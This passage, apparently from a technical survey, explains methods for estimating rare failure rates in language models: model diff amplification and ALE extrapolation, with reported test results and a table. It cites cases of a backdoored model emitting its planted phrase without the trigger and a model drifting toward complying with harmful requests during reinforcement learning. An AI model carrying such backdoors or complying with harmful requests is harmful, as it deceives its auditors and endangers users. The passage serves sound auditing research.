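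Importance sampling can miss failures that the proposal rarely produces. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses no separate proposal. It samples only from the audited model and devotes more of the budget to partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. But these responses are difficult to recognise. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, a million ordinary samples provide only about one example of a 1-in-a-million behaviour for training a guide.

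### Amplifying the log ratio

An auditor with both the base and the tuned model can amplify the difference between them to make rare changes more common. At each token, the auditor starts with the tuned model's log probabilities, adds α times the log ratio of tuned to base probability, renormalises, and samples. Suppose tuning raised a token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, amplification multiplies its odds by another 100, raising its probability to about 9 per cent.

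Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced the method in 2025 and reports three tests:

- Researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice of which 5 per cent was bad. Its answers to an unrelated question about a marriage were harmful 1 time in 10,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30.
- After 5 per cent of a reinforcement learning run, an OLMo model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 samples. The amplified version complied 1 time in 25. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied 1 time in 100.
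- A model with a hidden trigger produced its planted phrase without the trigger in 1 of 5,000 responses, and in 1 of 50 after amplification.

The second result is especially useful because it revealed a change long before ordinary sampling would have. The third depended on an imperfect backdoor, because there would have been nothing to amplify if training had left no trace without the trigger. Goodfire also warns that the method detects behaviours but does not measure how common they are, because it is designed to exaggerate their rates.

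### Extrapolating back to the original rate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use amplification to estimate how often rare failures occur. They study failures that fine-tuning suppressed, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the tuned model through the base model and beyond. They choose how far to go by measuring KL divergence on unlabelled samples, then label one batch of samples at the chosen distance.

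Each failure's token probabilities show how quickly that response becomes less likely as amplification decreases. The average of these rates over all failures is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. Suppose 12 per cent of responses fail at a point 5.5 steps from the tuned model, and the slope is 1.5 per step. If the slope stays constant, the tuned model's failure rate is 0.12 × exp(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of three.

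Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method on insecure code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly sampled rates, some of which were as low as a few in 100,000. Each labelled batch contained 1,024 responses. The researchers also reweighted the same batches by importance sampling. The table shows five of the 12 results for longer pieces of code, with each estimate given as a multiple of the directly sampled rate. "Coverage" is the share of directly sampled failures whose code also appeared among the failures in the amplified batch.

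| Benchmark task | Directly sampled rate | Extrapolation | Reweighting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, later checkpoint | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 502, later checkpoint | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 347, later checkpoint | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 61% |
| 329, earlier checkpoint | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 400, earlier checkpoint | 2.9% | 1.16 | 1.02 | 99% |

Reweighting worked well when the amplified model made the same mistakes as the audited one, but could be wrong by a factor of 77 when it did not. Extrapolation was less sensitive to coverage but failed when the slope changed along the way. An auditor cannot calculate coverage without the large direct sample, so Reichherzer and colleagues report extrapolation as the main estimate and use reweighting as a check. Agreement between the two is only partly reassuring, because both can be too low, as in the second row,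 where they are low by factors of about 8 and 24.

For short expressions, where each failure took a single form, reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation if the researchers first used labelled samples to choose the proposal. Its typical error was a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it used about 56,100 labels over 14 cases, compared with about 14,300.

These tests cover one model family, fixed prompts and short code, and the fine-tuning used examples of secure code rather than preferences. The method also works only if tuning made the failure more or less common. If the base and tuned models fail equally often and in the same ways, the log ratio gives no direction to amplify, and the auditor has to use another proposal or a much larger direct sample.
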